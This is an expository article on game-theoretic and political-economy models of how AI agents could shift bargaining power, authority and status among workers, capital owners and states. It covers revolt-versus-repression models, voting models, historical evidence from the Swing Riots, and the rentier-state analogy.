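# Equilibrium models of how AI agents shift power, authority and status among states, firms and institutions

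## Power, authority, status and the idea of an equilibrium

Equilibrium models of AI and power describe, usually in mathematical terms, how people, firms and governments will deal with one another once AI agents can do much of the work that once required people. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts for a person or organisation with little supervision. For example, an agent told to cut a company's shipping costs might spend a week gathering quotes, writing to carriers and booking freight. The models draw on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and on political economy, which studies how wealth and political power shape each other.

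Much of ordinary people's influence comes from others needing them. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and managers need subordinates who know the details. Where AI agents can supply the same things, people are needed less. The need for other things may grow, such as computer chips, electricity, and people whom clients trust to check an agent's work. Who gains influence depends on how everyone adjusts to these changes, which equilibrium models are used to work out.

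### Four terms that are easy to confuse

Power is the ability to get the outcomes one wants, including against the resistance of others. *Social hierarchy* (Magee and Galinsky, 2008) defines power more narrowly, as control over valued resources. That definition makes power easier to measure, but it fits poorly with a crowd that owns little and can still bring down a government. The broader definition is more useful here because revolt matters in several of the models.

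Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, while real authority is effective control over the decision and usually lies with whoever has the information. Aghion and Tirole (1997) draw this distinction in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. In their model, a superior can always overrule a subordinate but often has no reason to. If she has not had time to study the available projects and knows that some would be disastrous, choosing one herself is risky. She does better to approve whatever the subordinate proposes if he is well informed and wants roughly what she wants. Their examples come from several levels of a firm. Shareholders have little control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve their own divisions' projects with little scrutiny. This happens more as a superior's responsibilities widen. *Incomplete Contracts and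 the Internal Organization* describes a chief executive who oversees many similar units, can give each only a little attention, and so leaves more real authority to the people below.

Status is rank in others' esteem. Magee and Galinsky describe it as the respect one has in the eyes of others, and *What is social status* quotes the economist Chaim Fershtman, who defines it as a ranking. Nobody can move up a ranking unless somebody else moves down, whereas everyone's income can rise at once. Magee and Galinsky also argue that status perpetuates itself, because people expect more of those who already have it. If so, a profession may keep its standing for some time after its skills have stopped being scarce.

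Formal authority, real authority, status and power can each belong to a different party. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to schedule its operating theatres. The medical director has formal authority, because she signs the schedule every morning and may change any line of it. But she has only ten minutes to review two hundred cases, so she signs what the agent proposes. Real authority has passed to the agent or, if it follows its instructions closely, to the finance office that wrote them. The senior surgeon has the highest status in the hospital but cannot get his Tuesday slot back. The company that runs the agent has no right to decide anything about operations, and few patients have heard of it, but it has power because it can double its price now that the hospital has dismissed the clerks who used to do the scheduling.

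### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions available to each, and payoffs. A payoff is a number that represents how well a player does, by its own standards, under one combination of everyone's actions. An equilibrium is a situation in which no player can do better by changing only its own actions.

In a simple example, two rival law firms each choose whether to keep their junior lawyers or replace them with AI agents. If both keep their juniors, each firm earns 10. If only one automates, it undercuts its rival and earns 12, while the rival earns 5. If both automate, they compete on price, the savings go to clients, and each firm earns 7. An equilibrium is a situation in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. Both firms keeping their juniors is not an equilibrium, since either could move from 10 to 12 by automating. Both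 firms automating is one, since a firm that went back to juniors alone would drop from 7 to 5. An equilibrium need not be fair or good for the people in it, and in this one both firms earn less than if both had kept their juniors.

Comparative statics means comparing the equilibrium before and after one condition changes. If the cost of running agents rises by 1, a firm that automates earns 11 if its rival doesn't and 6 if its rival does. This still beats the 10 and 5 it would earn by keeping its juniors, so both firms still automate. If the cost rises by 3, automating earns only 9 and 4, and both firms keep their juniors. The switch happens when the rise is exactly 2. Typically, changes in cost have no effect on conduct over a wide range, and then everyone's conduct changes together at one point.

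Extrapolating from a trend would not predict the switch to automation or the disappointing earnings that follow. An observer who watched the first firm automate and saw its earnings rise from 10 to 12 might conclude that automation is worth 2 to a law firm. When the second firm acts on that conclusion, both end up earning 7, because the gain of 2 lasted only while the rival did not automate. The economist Robert Lucas made the general point about government policy in 1976, arguing that patterns in past data can break down when policy changes because people change what they do in response. People and institutions can respond to AI agents in many ways. Displaced workers may accept lower pay, students may choose other careers, professional bodies may rewrite their rules, and legislatures may impose taxes.

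Equilibrium forecasts depend on the modeller's assumptions about what the players want and know, and a wrong assumption can reverse the forecast. Some games also have several equilibria. For example, each citizen may be willing to join a protest only if many others do, so no protest and a mass protest can both be stable, and the model alone does not determine which will occur. Comparative statics also does not describe how players move from one equilibrium to the next. If the technology changes every few months, they may never reach an equilibrium, and the model can show at most the direction in which they are moving.

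### Dividing a joint product

Many questions about AI and power are bargaining problems, in which two parties can produce something together and must agree on how to divide it. The standard tool is a rule that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. Nash set a few conditions for a reasonable settlement, including that it waste nothing and treat identical parties identically. He proved that only one division meets them all, the one that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their outside options. A party's outside option is what it would get if it walked away. When the parties are dividing money and each values every extra unit equally, each gets its outside option plus half of what is left after both outside options are subtracted from the total.

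Suppose a worker and an employer together produce 100, and each could get 20 elsewhere. If they split the remaining 60 equally, each gets 50. An AI agent then becomes available that would let the employer make 70 without the worker. The worker could still get 20 elsewhere, so 10 is left to split, and the employer gets 75 and the worker 25.

| Case | Joint product | Worker's outside option | Employer's outside option | Worker gets | Employer gets |
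|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| AI could replace the worker | 100 | 20 | 70 | 25 | 75 |
| AI helps both sides equally if they part | 100 | 45 | 45 | 50 | 50 |
| AI could replace the worker and also makes the pair more productive | 160 | 20 | 70 | 55 | 105 |

In the second case, the worker's pay halves, although he works as well as before and keeps his job. The employer does not have to buy the agent, because its availability is enough to lower the worker's pay. A shift of power like this would show up in pay but not in layoff statistics.

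The other rows show what could prevent the loss. In general, the worker gets half of *J* + *w* − *e*, where *J* is the joint product, *w* the worker's outside option and *e* the employer's. His pay therefore falls only if AI improves the employer's outside option by more than it improves the joint product and his own outside option combined. Economists who disagree about AI and wages often disagree about which of these three numbers will change most. If the joint product is 100 and the worker's outside option is 20, the formula stops applying once the employer's outside option passes 80, because the two then have nothing to gain from working together and the employment ends.

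Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky argued in 1986, however, that a threat to leave affects the bargain only if leaving would beat the deal on the table. On their view, an employer whose alternative rises from 20 to 45 gains nothing, because 45 is still worse than the 50 she already has. If her alternative rises to 70, the threat becomes credible, so she gets 70 and the worker keeps 30. Under both this theory and Nash's, a better alternative never hurts the party that has it. But under Nash's rule pay starts to fall with the first improvement in AI, while on the rival view it holds steady until agents are nearly good enough to replace the worker, and then falls.

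### What agents can do in late 2026, and who uses them

How much the employer's alternative has improved depends on the work. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with 50% success. METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the November 2026 update finds that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who wrote the update, add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allows for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and finds that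 the doubling time never moves by as much as 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Agents are weaker where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that benchmark-based estimates of the horizon at 80% success are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reports for its own internal work. Both findings suggest that agents will first replace people in work whose results are easy to check.

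Many businesses use AI, but mostly in limited ways. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 40% of respondents at companies with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%. In a survey by the services company Genpact, 79% of respondents had agents in production but only 20% used them broadly and consistently (EconoTimes, *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking*, 2026). Figures for AI of any kind vary even more. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of American businesses use it, while *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) puts the figure at 69%, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. *AI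 adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) attributes such gaps to differences in which firms a survey covers and what it counts as use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 66% of American firms that use AI do so solely to assist with tasks that people still do. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed for *Firm Data on AI* saw no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years, and the executives expected AI to cut jobs by 0.7% over the next three. The models therefore mostly describe a shift that has not yet happened, and there is little data so far to test them against.

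### Where the approach came from

Models of how AI agents shift power draw on older work, including the study of revolution and the theory of the firm. In the early 2000s the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson modelled a rich elite that faces a threat of revolt and can repress it, buy it off or share power. Buying it off runs into a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because a party that will be stronger later cannot bind itself to keep it. Once the crowd goes home, the elite can stop paying. Granting the vote is a way to make the promise last. In the theory of the firm, Herbert Simon defined authority in 1951 as the right to select another person's actions at work, and Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart traced it in 1986 to the ownership of assets. Aghion and Tirole then asked when a person with that right has actual control.

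Since 2024, researchers have been applying these tools to AI. Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr have modelled how automation changes the choice between redistribution and repression, and the economist Tyler Cowen has written about how AI affects status. The computer scientists Jan Kulveit and David Duvenaud, with colleagues, have argued that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture in small steps, which they call gradual disempowerment.

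Several members of that group also started a series of workshops on what they call post-AGI civilizational equilibria. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially any intellectual work a person can. Duvenaud, Kulveit, Nora Ammann and Raymond Douglas organised the first workshop, held on 14 July 2025 (Schaeffer, 2025, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*). The broad questions in the announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, were whether having every AI system faithfully serve one person would solve the world's coordination problems, whether values that bring no competitive advantage must die out when competition drives everyone towards bare subsistence, and whether civilisation could settle into several quite different stable states.

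At a workshop on post-AGI futures, Morgan MacInnes presented work with Allan Dafoe arguing from history that technological competition can push states to reduce their own citizens' protections. Liam Patell replied with a game-theoretic model in which citizens' welfare survives under certain conditions. One such condition, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, is that only two states compete. The result, presented in a six-minute talk, is narrow, but it turned a disagreement about history into the answerable question of what happens with three states or ten. Duvenaud said "there is still basically no plan or positive vision out there" and worried that outsiders would take the event as a sign that experts had matters in hand.

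The second workshop, held in San Diego on 3 December 2025, narrowed the inquiry by assuming that AI will transform society and that people will be able to control it. Its announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, asked, among other things, which ways of redistributing economic power would be politically stable. That is harder to answer than which would be fair, because a scheme is stable only if those who could overturn it prefer to leave it alone. The organisers planned a third meeting in Berkeley on 23 and 24 May 2026 and listed political economy first among its themes. The call for applications, again titled *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, asked how political systems can adapt to a world in which humans are no longer necessary, and what the equilibrium would look like.

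## Owners, workers and the choice between redistribution and repression

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, an elite facing unrest can repress it, redistribute income or extend the vote. Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, conclude that automation shifts this choice towards repression, because keeping workers content costs owners more as automation spreads, while they assume that the cost of policing workers stays at the same share of output.

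### A model of revolt

The model economy consists of many tasks, and capital and labour can do any of them equally well. Capital includes robots and AI as well as ordinary machines. Some people own capital and do no work, and the rest work and own nothing. Firms give each task to whichever is cheaper. With *K* units of capital and *L* workers, competition leads firms to automate a share *K*/(*K* + *L*) of the tasks, and a worker and a unit of capital then each earn 1. If capital doubles, firms automate more and output grows, but a worker still earns 1, so all the extra income goes to the owners.

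Some workers then get a chance to revolt. A worker who joins gives up her wage, *w*, bears a further cost *c*, such as the danger of injury, and gets a reward *b* if the revolt succeeds. A successful revolt takes everything the owners have, so Acemoglu and colleagues set *b* equal to *β* times capital income per worker, where *β* measures the strength of the threat. Only workers who take part get the reward. If all workers shared it, each would do best to stay at home while others fought.

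A revolt succeeds only if enough people join, and nobody knows exactly how many that is. Each worker has her own slightly inaccurate impression of the regime's strength, and joins if it looks weak enough. Economists call this set-up a global game. The small differences in what workers believe leave only one equilibrium, where otherwise both no protest and mass protest could be stable.

The regime's chance of survival can be calculated from the choice of a worker who is undecided about joining the revolt. For her, the chance of success times *b* equals what she gives up, *w* + *c*. If *w* + *c* is a quarter of *b*, she is undecided when she thinks the revolt has a 25% chance of success. She cannot tell whether her impression of the regime is more or less hopeful than other people's, so every turnout from 0 to 100% seems equally likely to her. A 25% chance of success therefore means that the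 revolt needs a turnout of 75%. A regime survives if toppling it would take a higher turnout than that, and falls otherwise. If the required turnout is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100%, the regime survives 25% of the time. In general, it survives with probability (*w* + *c*)/*b*.

Suppose *c* is 0, *L* is 10 and *β* is 4. At market wages and a capital stock of 5, capital income per worker is 0.5, *b* is 2, and the regime survives with probability 0.5, so the owners' expected income is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. At a capital stock of 10, *b* is 4 and the probability drops to 0.25, so doubling the owners' capital leaves their expected income unchanged at 0.25 × 10 = 2.5.

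But no single firm has a reason to automate less. Automating one more warehouse barely changes the national wage, so a firm compares the cost of a machine with the cost of a worker and ignores the small risk it adds for every other owner. Because each firm does this, the market produces more automation than owners would choose as a group.

If revolt were impossible, owners would automate more tasks than the market does. Automating more tasks pushes wages down, and up to a point owners gain more from lower wages than they lose from lower output. The figures from here on assume a Cobb-Douglas function, in which each task takes a fixed share of spending. With 10 units of capital and 10 workers, the market automates half the tasks and output is 20. Owners safe from revolt would automate 78%, which would cut output to 16.9 but raise their own income from 10 to 13.2.

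### Three instruments

Acemoglu and colleagues then introduce a capitalist state, a government that maximises the expected income of capital owners. It can limit or increase automation, and it can combine this with redistribution or repression.

A government that cares only about owners ends up maximising total wages if it can only regulate. Owners' expected income is their capital income multiplied by the chance of keeping it. The reward for revolt is proportional to capital income, so any increase in that income reduces the chance of keeping it by the same proportion, and the two effects cancel. When *c* is 0, owners' expected income equals the total wage bill divided by *β*. The government therefore chooses the same level of automation as a government of workers that could also only regulate.

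Redistribution means taxing all income and spending the proceeds on a public good, such as health care, which workers lose if they revolt. Workers value each unit spent at *α*, and Acemoglu and colleagues assume that *α* exceeds 2. This assumption favours redistribution, since few public services are worth more than twice their cost to the people who use them. A higher tax makes the regime safer but leaves owners with less income. The best rate for owners is (*α* − 2*s*)/(2*α* − 2*s*), where *s* is the labour share. This rate rises as the labour share falls, because workers who earn less have less to lose by revolting, so the state must give them more. With *α* at 3, the rate is 0.375 when workers receive 60% of income and 0.464 when they receive 20%, and it approaches one half as their share approaches zero.

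Repression costs a fixed share of output and holds the chance of a successful revolt at some low level, whatever workers earn. Suppose it costs 60% of output and 5% of revolts succeed anyway. A capital stock of 10 then gives the following results:

| Policy | Tasks automated | Output | Total wages before tax | Owners' income before tax or repression | Regime survives | Owners' expected income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
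| Market alone | 50% | 20.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 25% | 2.5 |
| Regulation alone | 22% | 16.9 | 13.2 | 3.7 | 90% | 3.3 |
| Regulation and redistribution | 40% | 19.6 | 11.8 | 7.8 | 94% | 4.6 |
| Regulation and repression | 95% | 12.3 | 0.65 | 11.65 | 95% | 4.1 |

At this capital stock, owners prefer redistribution. At a capital stock of 20, they expect 6.4 from redistribution and 7.9 from repression, so they repress.

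### Why automation and repression reinforce each other

A state that redistributes has to limit automation, because each further task it automates lowers wages, increases the gain from revolt and requires a higher tax. A state that represses is already protected from revolt, so it can automate freely. It automates even more than the 78% that owners would choose if there were no threat. Repression costs a share of total output, so when excessive automation reduces output, it also reduces that cost, and owners bear only part of the loss.

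The reinforcement also works in the opposite direction. More capital makes automation more profitable, and the more an economy automates, the more redistribution costs relative to repression. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if repression is the better choice at one capital stock, it is also the better choice at every larger one. An economy that saves enough to keep growing may therefore redistribute for a while and later switch permanently to repression.

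In the example, the switch comes when the capital stock is between 12 and 13. Over that step, total pre-tax wages drop from 12 to 0.7, and output falls by more than a quarter. Workers would have had no warning, since automation would have grown slowly in the years before, and taxes and public services would have grown with it.

Owners can still prefer redistribution if repression is costly, if the risk of revolt remains high despite repression, or if workers highly value a public good. In the long run, redistribution lasts only if *β* is no greater than *α*/(4(1 − *R*)(1 − *χ*)), where *R* is the share of output that repression costs and *χ* is the chance that a revolt succeeds despite repression. In the example, that limit is about 2, and *β* is 4. As the economy approaches full automation, owners who redistribute give up half their income, and the regime survives only 37.5% of the time.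 Owners who repress keep 40% of their income, and the regime survives 95% of the time. Redistribution would allow faster growth while the regime lasted, but owners choose repression because it gives them a higher expected income.

Acemoglu and colleagues exclude threats so weak that redistribution could remove them entirely, which in the long run means considering only values of *β* above *α*/2. Within that range, redistribution can last only if repression consumes roughly half of output or more. Below it, a low tax can be enough to prevent revolt. If *α* is 3 and *β* only 0.6, the same formula for survival implies that a 20% tax would deter revolt completely, even in a fully automated economy. Owners would then prefer the tax to any repression that cost more than 20% of output. The finding that economies drift towards repression therefore holds only for threats of a certain strength. Nobody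 has measured *β*, so it is unknown whether actual threats are that strong.

A second reason for caution is that the illustrations in *Automation and Repression* set the cost of repression at 40% to 80% of output, far above what governments spend on police and armies. If the cost is 10%, owners in the example get 11.0 from repression and 4.6 from redistribution, even with a capital stock of only 10. Taken literally, the model then implies that owners would already choose repression. Either the threat of revolt in rich countries is weak, or repression has costs that do not appear in a police budget, such as the need to keep the police and soldiers loyal. AI could lower those costs by automating surveillance and force, as the next section discusses.

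Firms can also create tasks that only people do, but they create too few from the owners' point of view, because each firm ignores the fact that higher wages make everyone safer. A capitalist state corrects this, but the threshold at which it turns to repression stays the same, because the labour share depends on the fraction of tasks that machines do, and the state still sets that fraction.

### Democracy

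Acemoglu and colleagues also consider an economy that starts as a democracy. Workers are the majority and set the highest tax they can collect, while owners choose the level of automation. Owners can stage a coup and install a repressive state at the same cost as before. They do so if the tax takes more from them than repression would, so democracy survives in the model only if its ability to tax is limited. In the example, owners with a capital stock of 10 overthrow a democracy that can tax more than 69% of income. This threshold falls to 66% at a stock of 20 and towards 62% at larger stocks.

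Workers would do better to promise a tax just low enough to make a coup unattractive. But they have their own commitment problem, because a majority cannot bind itself not to raise the tax next year. The model leaves out the courts, constitutions and second chambers that exist partly to make such promises believable, and it leaves out resistance to the coup. In the model, if repression cost 10% of output and the capital stock were 10, owners would overthrow any democracy able to tax more than about 17%. Many democracies tax well above that and face no coup, so removing an elected government probably costs owners much more than the model assumes.

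### Do owners act as one, and are they a separate class?

It is odd that owners in the model can organise a coup but cannot agree among themselves to automate less. This may be because a coup needs only a few dozen people, while limiting automation needs every firm in the country to cooperate. Even so, owners have conflicting interests. A company that sells AI agents gains from automation everywhere, while a supermarket chain needs customers with wages to spend. A state that limits automation must also worry about rival states that do not.

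Rulers have sometimes limited automation for the reason described in the model. One example from Acemoglu and colleagues is the Roman emperor Vespasian, who rewarded an engineer for a cheap way of moving columns but declined to use it, saying that he had to feed the poor. Elizabeth I is said to have rejected William Lee's knitting machine because it would ruin her subjects. Both monarchs had their own thrones to protect, which is not quite the same as acting for the owners of capital.

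The split between owners and workers fits some assets better than others. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, report US values of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. So many Americans own something, but few own much of the companies that would profit from automation.

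Wider ownership would make the regime in the model more likely to survive, because workers would have more to lose from a revolt and less to seize. Suppose workers held a fifth of the capital in the market case with a stock of 10, and would lose their dividends if they revolted. A worker would have 1.2 to lose instead of 1, and only four fifths of the capital would be there to seize. The regime's chance of survival would rise from 25% to 37.5%, and the remaining owners' expected income would rise from 2.5 to 3, so they would gain by giving away a fifth of their capital. Growiec and colleagues reach a related conclusion from the economics alone, arguing that when AI can do all essential work, only policies that spread the income from capital, such as giving every citizen a stake in it or paying a basic income out of capital taxes, can lastingly reduce inequality.

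Workers also differ among themselves. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), Acemoglu defines the working class as everyone who earns a living mainly through the labour market, and agrees when Tyler Cowen asks whether that includes the professors who decide on tenure at MIT. A class that includes both cleaners and professors has trouble coordinating, and automation will not reach all its members at once.

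Cowen also disputes the first step of the argument, that automation lowers the labour share. He cites a study of France up to 2019 that found no such effect, and says the American labour share has fallen only from 62% to 60% once pay in company stock is counted. Acemoglu answers that the evidence from firms and industries is clear, and that national figures are harder to interpret because they also reflect shifts between companies and the creation of new tasks. If Cowen's figures are right, the ratio of labour income to capital income has fallen from 1.63 to 1.5. In the revolt model with *c* at 0, that lowers the chance of survival by about 8% of its previous level, a modest change for decades of automation.

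### Politics without revolt

In the model, the only threat workers can make against owners is to take everything. But most conflict over income is about shares, and it takes place through strikes, donations and elections. *A theory of redistributive conflict for the age of automation* (Balcázar, 2025) models that kind of conflict as a contest. Firms divide their money between machines and political influence, workers divide their effort between their jobs and politics, and each side's share of output depends on how much influence it exerts.

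Automation affects this contest by changing what a worker gives up when she leaves work for politics, much as the wage does in the revolt model. When machines make her skills less valuable, she gives up less by campaigning, so she campaigns more. Balcázar expects AI to have this effect on coders and writers, among others. The extra political effort reduces both output and inequality. When machines make workers more productive, workers have more reason to stay at work and less to take part in politics, and firms can end up with a larger share. Firms still get the larger share in equilibrium if they start with more resources. Political effort is therefore a weaker threat than revolt but easier to carry out, and owners cannot remove it by hiring police unless they also suspend ordinary politics.

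In voting models, citizens decide how far automation goes. In *Towards a Political Economy of Automation* (Jacobs and Zamparelli, 2025), a household's preferred level depends on how much of its income comes from capital and how much from work. With a capital stock of 10 in the paper's worked example, people who live on wages alone want machines to do 22% of tasks, people who live on capital alone want 78%, and the market outcome is 50%. People with both kinds of income want something in between. If wealth is more concentrated than work, the median voter lives mostly on wages, and one person, one vote leads to less automation than would maximise output. Weighting votes by wealth might lead to too much. Greater concentration of wealth makes both errors worse in the model, and the labour share differs greatly between the two voting systems in a version fitted to American data.

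The productivity of automation can matter as much as who votes. *Democratic regulation of AI in the workplace* (Roy and Saha, 2025) models two parties that compete by promising limits on automation and a division of the gains. Machines displace less skilled workers first. If automation is highly productive, the winning party allows as much of it as possible, which exposes every worker to redundancy, and shares the whole surplus among them. Most workers then expect to earn more than their old wage. If the surplus is small, the parties stop automation before it reaches the median worker. Workers less skilled than the median lose their protection and get no compensation, because the majority is safe and has no need to pay them.

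This is nearly the reverse of the revolt model, in which owners abandon redistribution in the richer, more automated economy. Voters and owners both want the gains from productive machines, but the models differ in who decides. Voters who control both automation and taxes can take the gains, while owners who control the state can keep them. The voting models leave out the possibility that owners refuse to accept the result of the vote, even though a party that promises workers the entire surplus gives owners the strongest possible reason for a coup.

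The prediction also depends on what displaced workers do next. *Electoral politics over automation in a dual economy*, by Roy and Saha, models a developing country in which people who lose jobs in the modern sector move into the traditional one and push down wages there, so workers whom machines can't replace oppose automation too. If the traditional sector is large, voters block automation altogether.

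### Evidence on unrest

The most detailed evidence that automation causes revolt comes from the Swing Riots, in which English farm workers burned property, attacked officials and smashed threshing machines between 1830 and 1832. Threshing, which separates grain from the stalk, had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) compares 9,674 parishes, matching more than 3,000 incidents with newspaper advertisements and farm surveys that mentioned threshing machines. The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1% in those with one.

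Machines and riots might have shared some other cause, or farmers might have avoided machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth addressed this by using differences in soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Clay parishes had been no calmer than others before 1830, yet they bought fewer machines and then had fewer riots. By this method, each additional machine led to about 6.5 more riots, compared with fewer than 0.4 in the direct comparison. The higher figure is hard to take literally because the average parish had 0.3 riots. Most machines were never advertised, so each recorded machine may represent several. The evidence that machines caused unrest is much stronger than the evidence for the size of the effect.

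Two other findings fit the idea that people revolt when they have little to lose, which is one half of the formula for survival. The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns as in the more distant half, presumably because a displaced labourer near a town could find other work. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons and villagers had lost their grazing. Neither finding tests the other half of the formula, in which workers revolt because owners have become richer, even if the workers are no worse off. Farm workers in 1830 were losing their winter income, so the Swing Riots provide little evidence about an economy in which AI agents enrich owners while wages hold steady.

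The riots also count against the assumption that firms ignore the risk of revolt. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone, and each belonged to a particular farmer. Caprettini and Voth mention a farmer in Oxfordshire who put his surplus labourers to work with spades instead of using a plough. *Rage Against the Machines* (Voth and Caprettini 2017), an earlier version of the study, reports that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in areas where people had rioted. When protesters can single out the owner who automates, he bears much of the risk himself, and firms automate less than the model predicts. Protesters could find data centres easily, but they would find it harder to punish the thousands of firms that rent agents from them one by one.

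Army units put down the unrest, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. Soon afterwards, Britain made concessions through institutional reform. Other governments have also mixed repression and concessions. Acemoglu and colleagues describe how Mexico repressed miners who feared displacement, while American authorities met the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 with new forms of compensation. Brazil answered the land protests of the mid-1990s with both. In the model, a state never combines them, because once it represses, the risk of revolt is fixed and payments would not reduce it. If repression in practice works less well on desperate people than on comfortable ones, a state has reason to do both at once, and the link between automation and repression weakens.

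In rich democracies today, people who lose from automation mostly respond by voting against the established parties. Political scientists Aina Gallego and Thomas Kurer called this the literature's most consistent finding in a 2022 review. Even that response depends on whom people blame. In a survey of 3,500 Americans led by the political scientist Leonardo Baccini, respondents were more likely to favour authoritarian leaders when companies moved jobs abroad than when machines took them, although automation tends to destroy more jobs (McGill University, 2026). In the revolt model, by contrast, a lost wage counts the same whatever the cause. The survey measured attitudes, not conduct, but it suggests that owners may face less anger over automation than its effect on wages would imply, at least while voters see automation as nobody's decision.

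## Rulers' need for citizens' taxes, service and consent

In the revolt model, the government buys repression for a fixed share of output and never lacks police to carry it out. Real governments need people willing to serve in the police, taxpayers to fund them and, in a democracy, enough voters who will tolerate the repression. Citizens therefore have some power over their rulers even when nobody is planning a revolt. AI agents could reduce that power by replacing people as a source of revenue, carrying out orders in their place, and making their opinions easier to change.

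### Taxes and the rentier state

A rentier state gets most of its income from a natural resource, usually oil, and taxes its citizens little. Hussein Mahdavy described the type in 1970 in a study of Iran. Political scientists have since argued that a government that lives on taxes has a selfish reason to build schools, roads and honest courts, because it grows richer when its citizens do. It also needs taxpayers' cooperation, since they can hide income, work less or emigrate, and they can demand a say in how the government spends their money. A government that sells oil can keep taxes low, pay off the few people who could remove it and neglect the rest.

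*The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, applies the argument to AI. If AI does most of the work, governments will rely on taxes from AI companies and the firms that use their systems. Parents may still want human teachers, but the state will have no financial reason to pay for schools, because spending on education will no longer raise tax revenue. Drago and Laine suggest tracking where government revenue comes from. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of it in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine expect AI to cause a worse problem than oil does, because oil runs out and oil states still need people to run them.

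Laine also argues that money buys factories more easily than it hires talented people, who are hard to recognise and often have their own goals. This is one reason why newcomers with little money sometimes beat rich incumbents. AI agents can be bought and copied, so owners of capital would no longer have to win talented people over, and talented people would lose their usual route to influence. Strikes would also become less effective. A basic income could keep everyone comfortable, but its recipients would have little power to make it continue.

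Rulers who have no financial reason to provide for their citizens may still have other reasons to do so. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat ruled each country for decades from the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on the use of AI models, lists Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty, but Oman's mortality figures make that very hard to believe.

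Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the political scientists who drew this comparison, attribute the difference to the threats the rulers faced. Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman in 1970, during a rebellion in the south, and spent heavily on public services. The revolt model predicts similar spending when the threat is serious and repression is expensive. Drago and Laine reply that a regime that has bought off its people can always go back to repressing them, and that AI surveillance and drones would remove the threat that made it generous. If they are right, losing tax revenue from workers does the most damage only when rulers also no longer need people to carry out their orders.

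### What oil did to democracy

The argument rests on a comparison with oil, but researchers disagree about whether oil has harmed democracy. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, reviews the research and finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, had found no sign that dependence on oil or minerals undermined democracy. They followed each country over time, in data that eventually went back to 1800, whereas most earlier studies compared oil states with other states. Those two groups differ in many ways besides oil. A country with a weak government and little industry, for example, may end up both dependent on oil and undemocratic, without either causing the other. The published version of the paper (2011) calls such comparisons the most serious flaw in the older work.

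Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the same data and models and concluded that both sides were partly right. Most of the two centuries of data provide no evidence about oil's effect, because no country produced as much as $100 worth per person, in 2007 dollars, until 1918, and only four did by 1949. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, other countries did so at more than twice the rate of oil producers, or five times the rate if only countries with at least $500 of oil per person count as producers.

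Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the oil profits. Until the 1970s, a handful of international companies owned the wells, controlled the shipping and kept most of the profit. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced better contracts on the companies, and the profit went to the rulers. The explanation fits the timing well, but the 1970s also brought two oil price shocks, which made the same wells worth far more.

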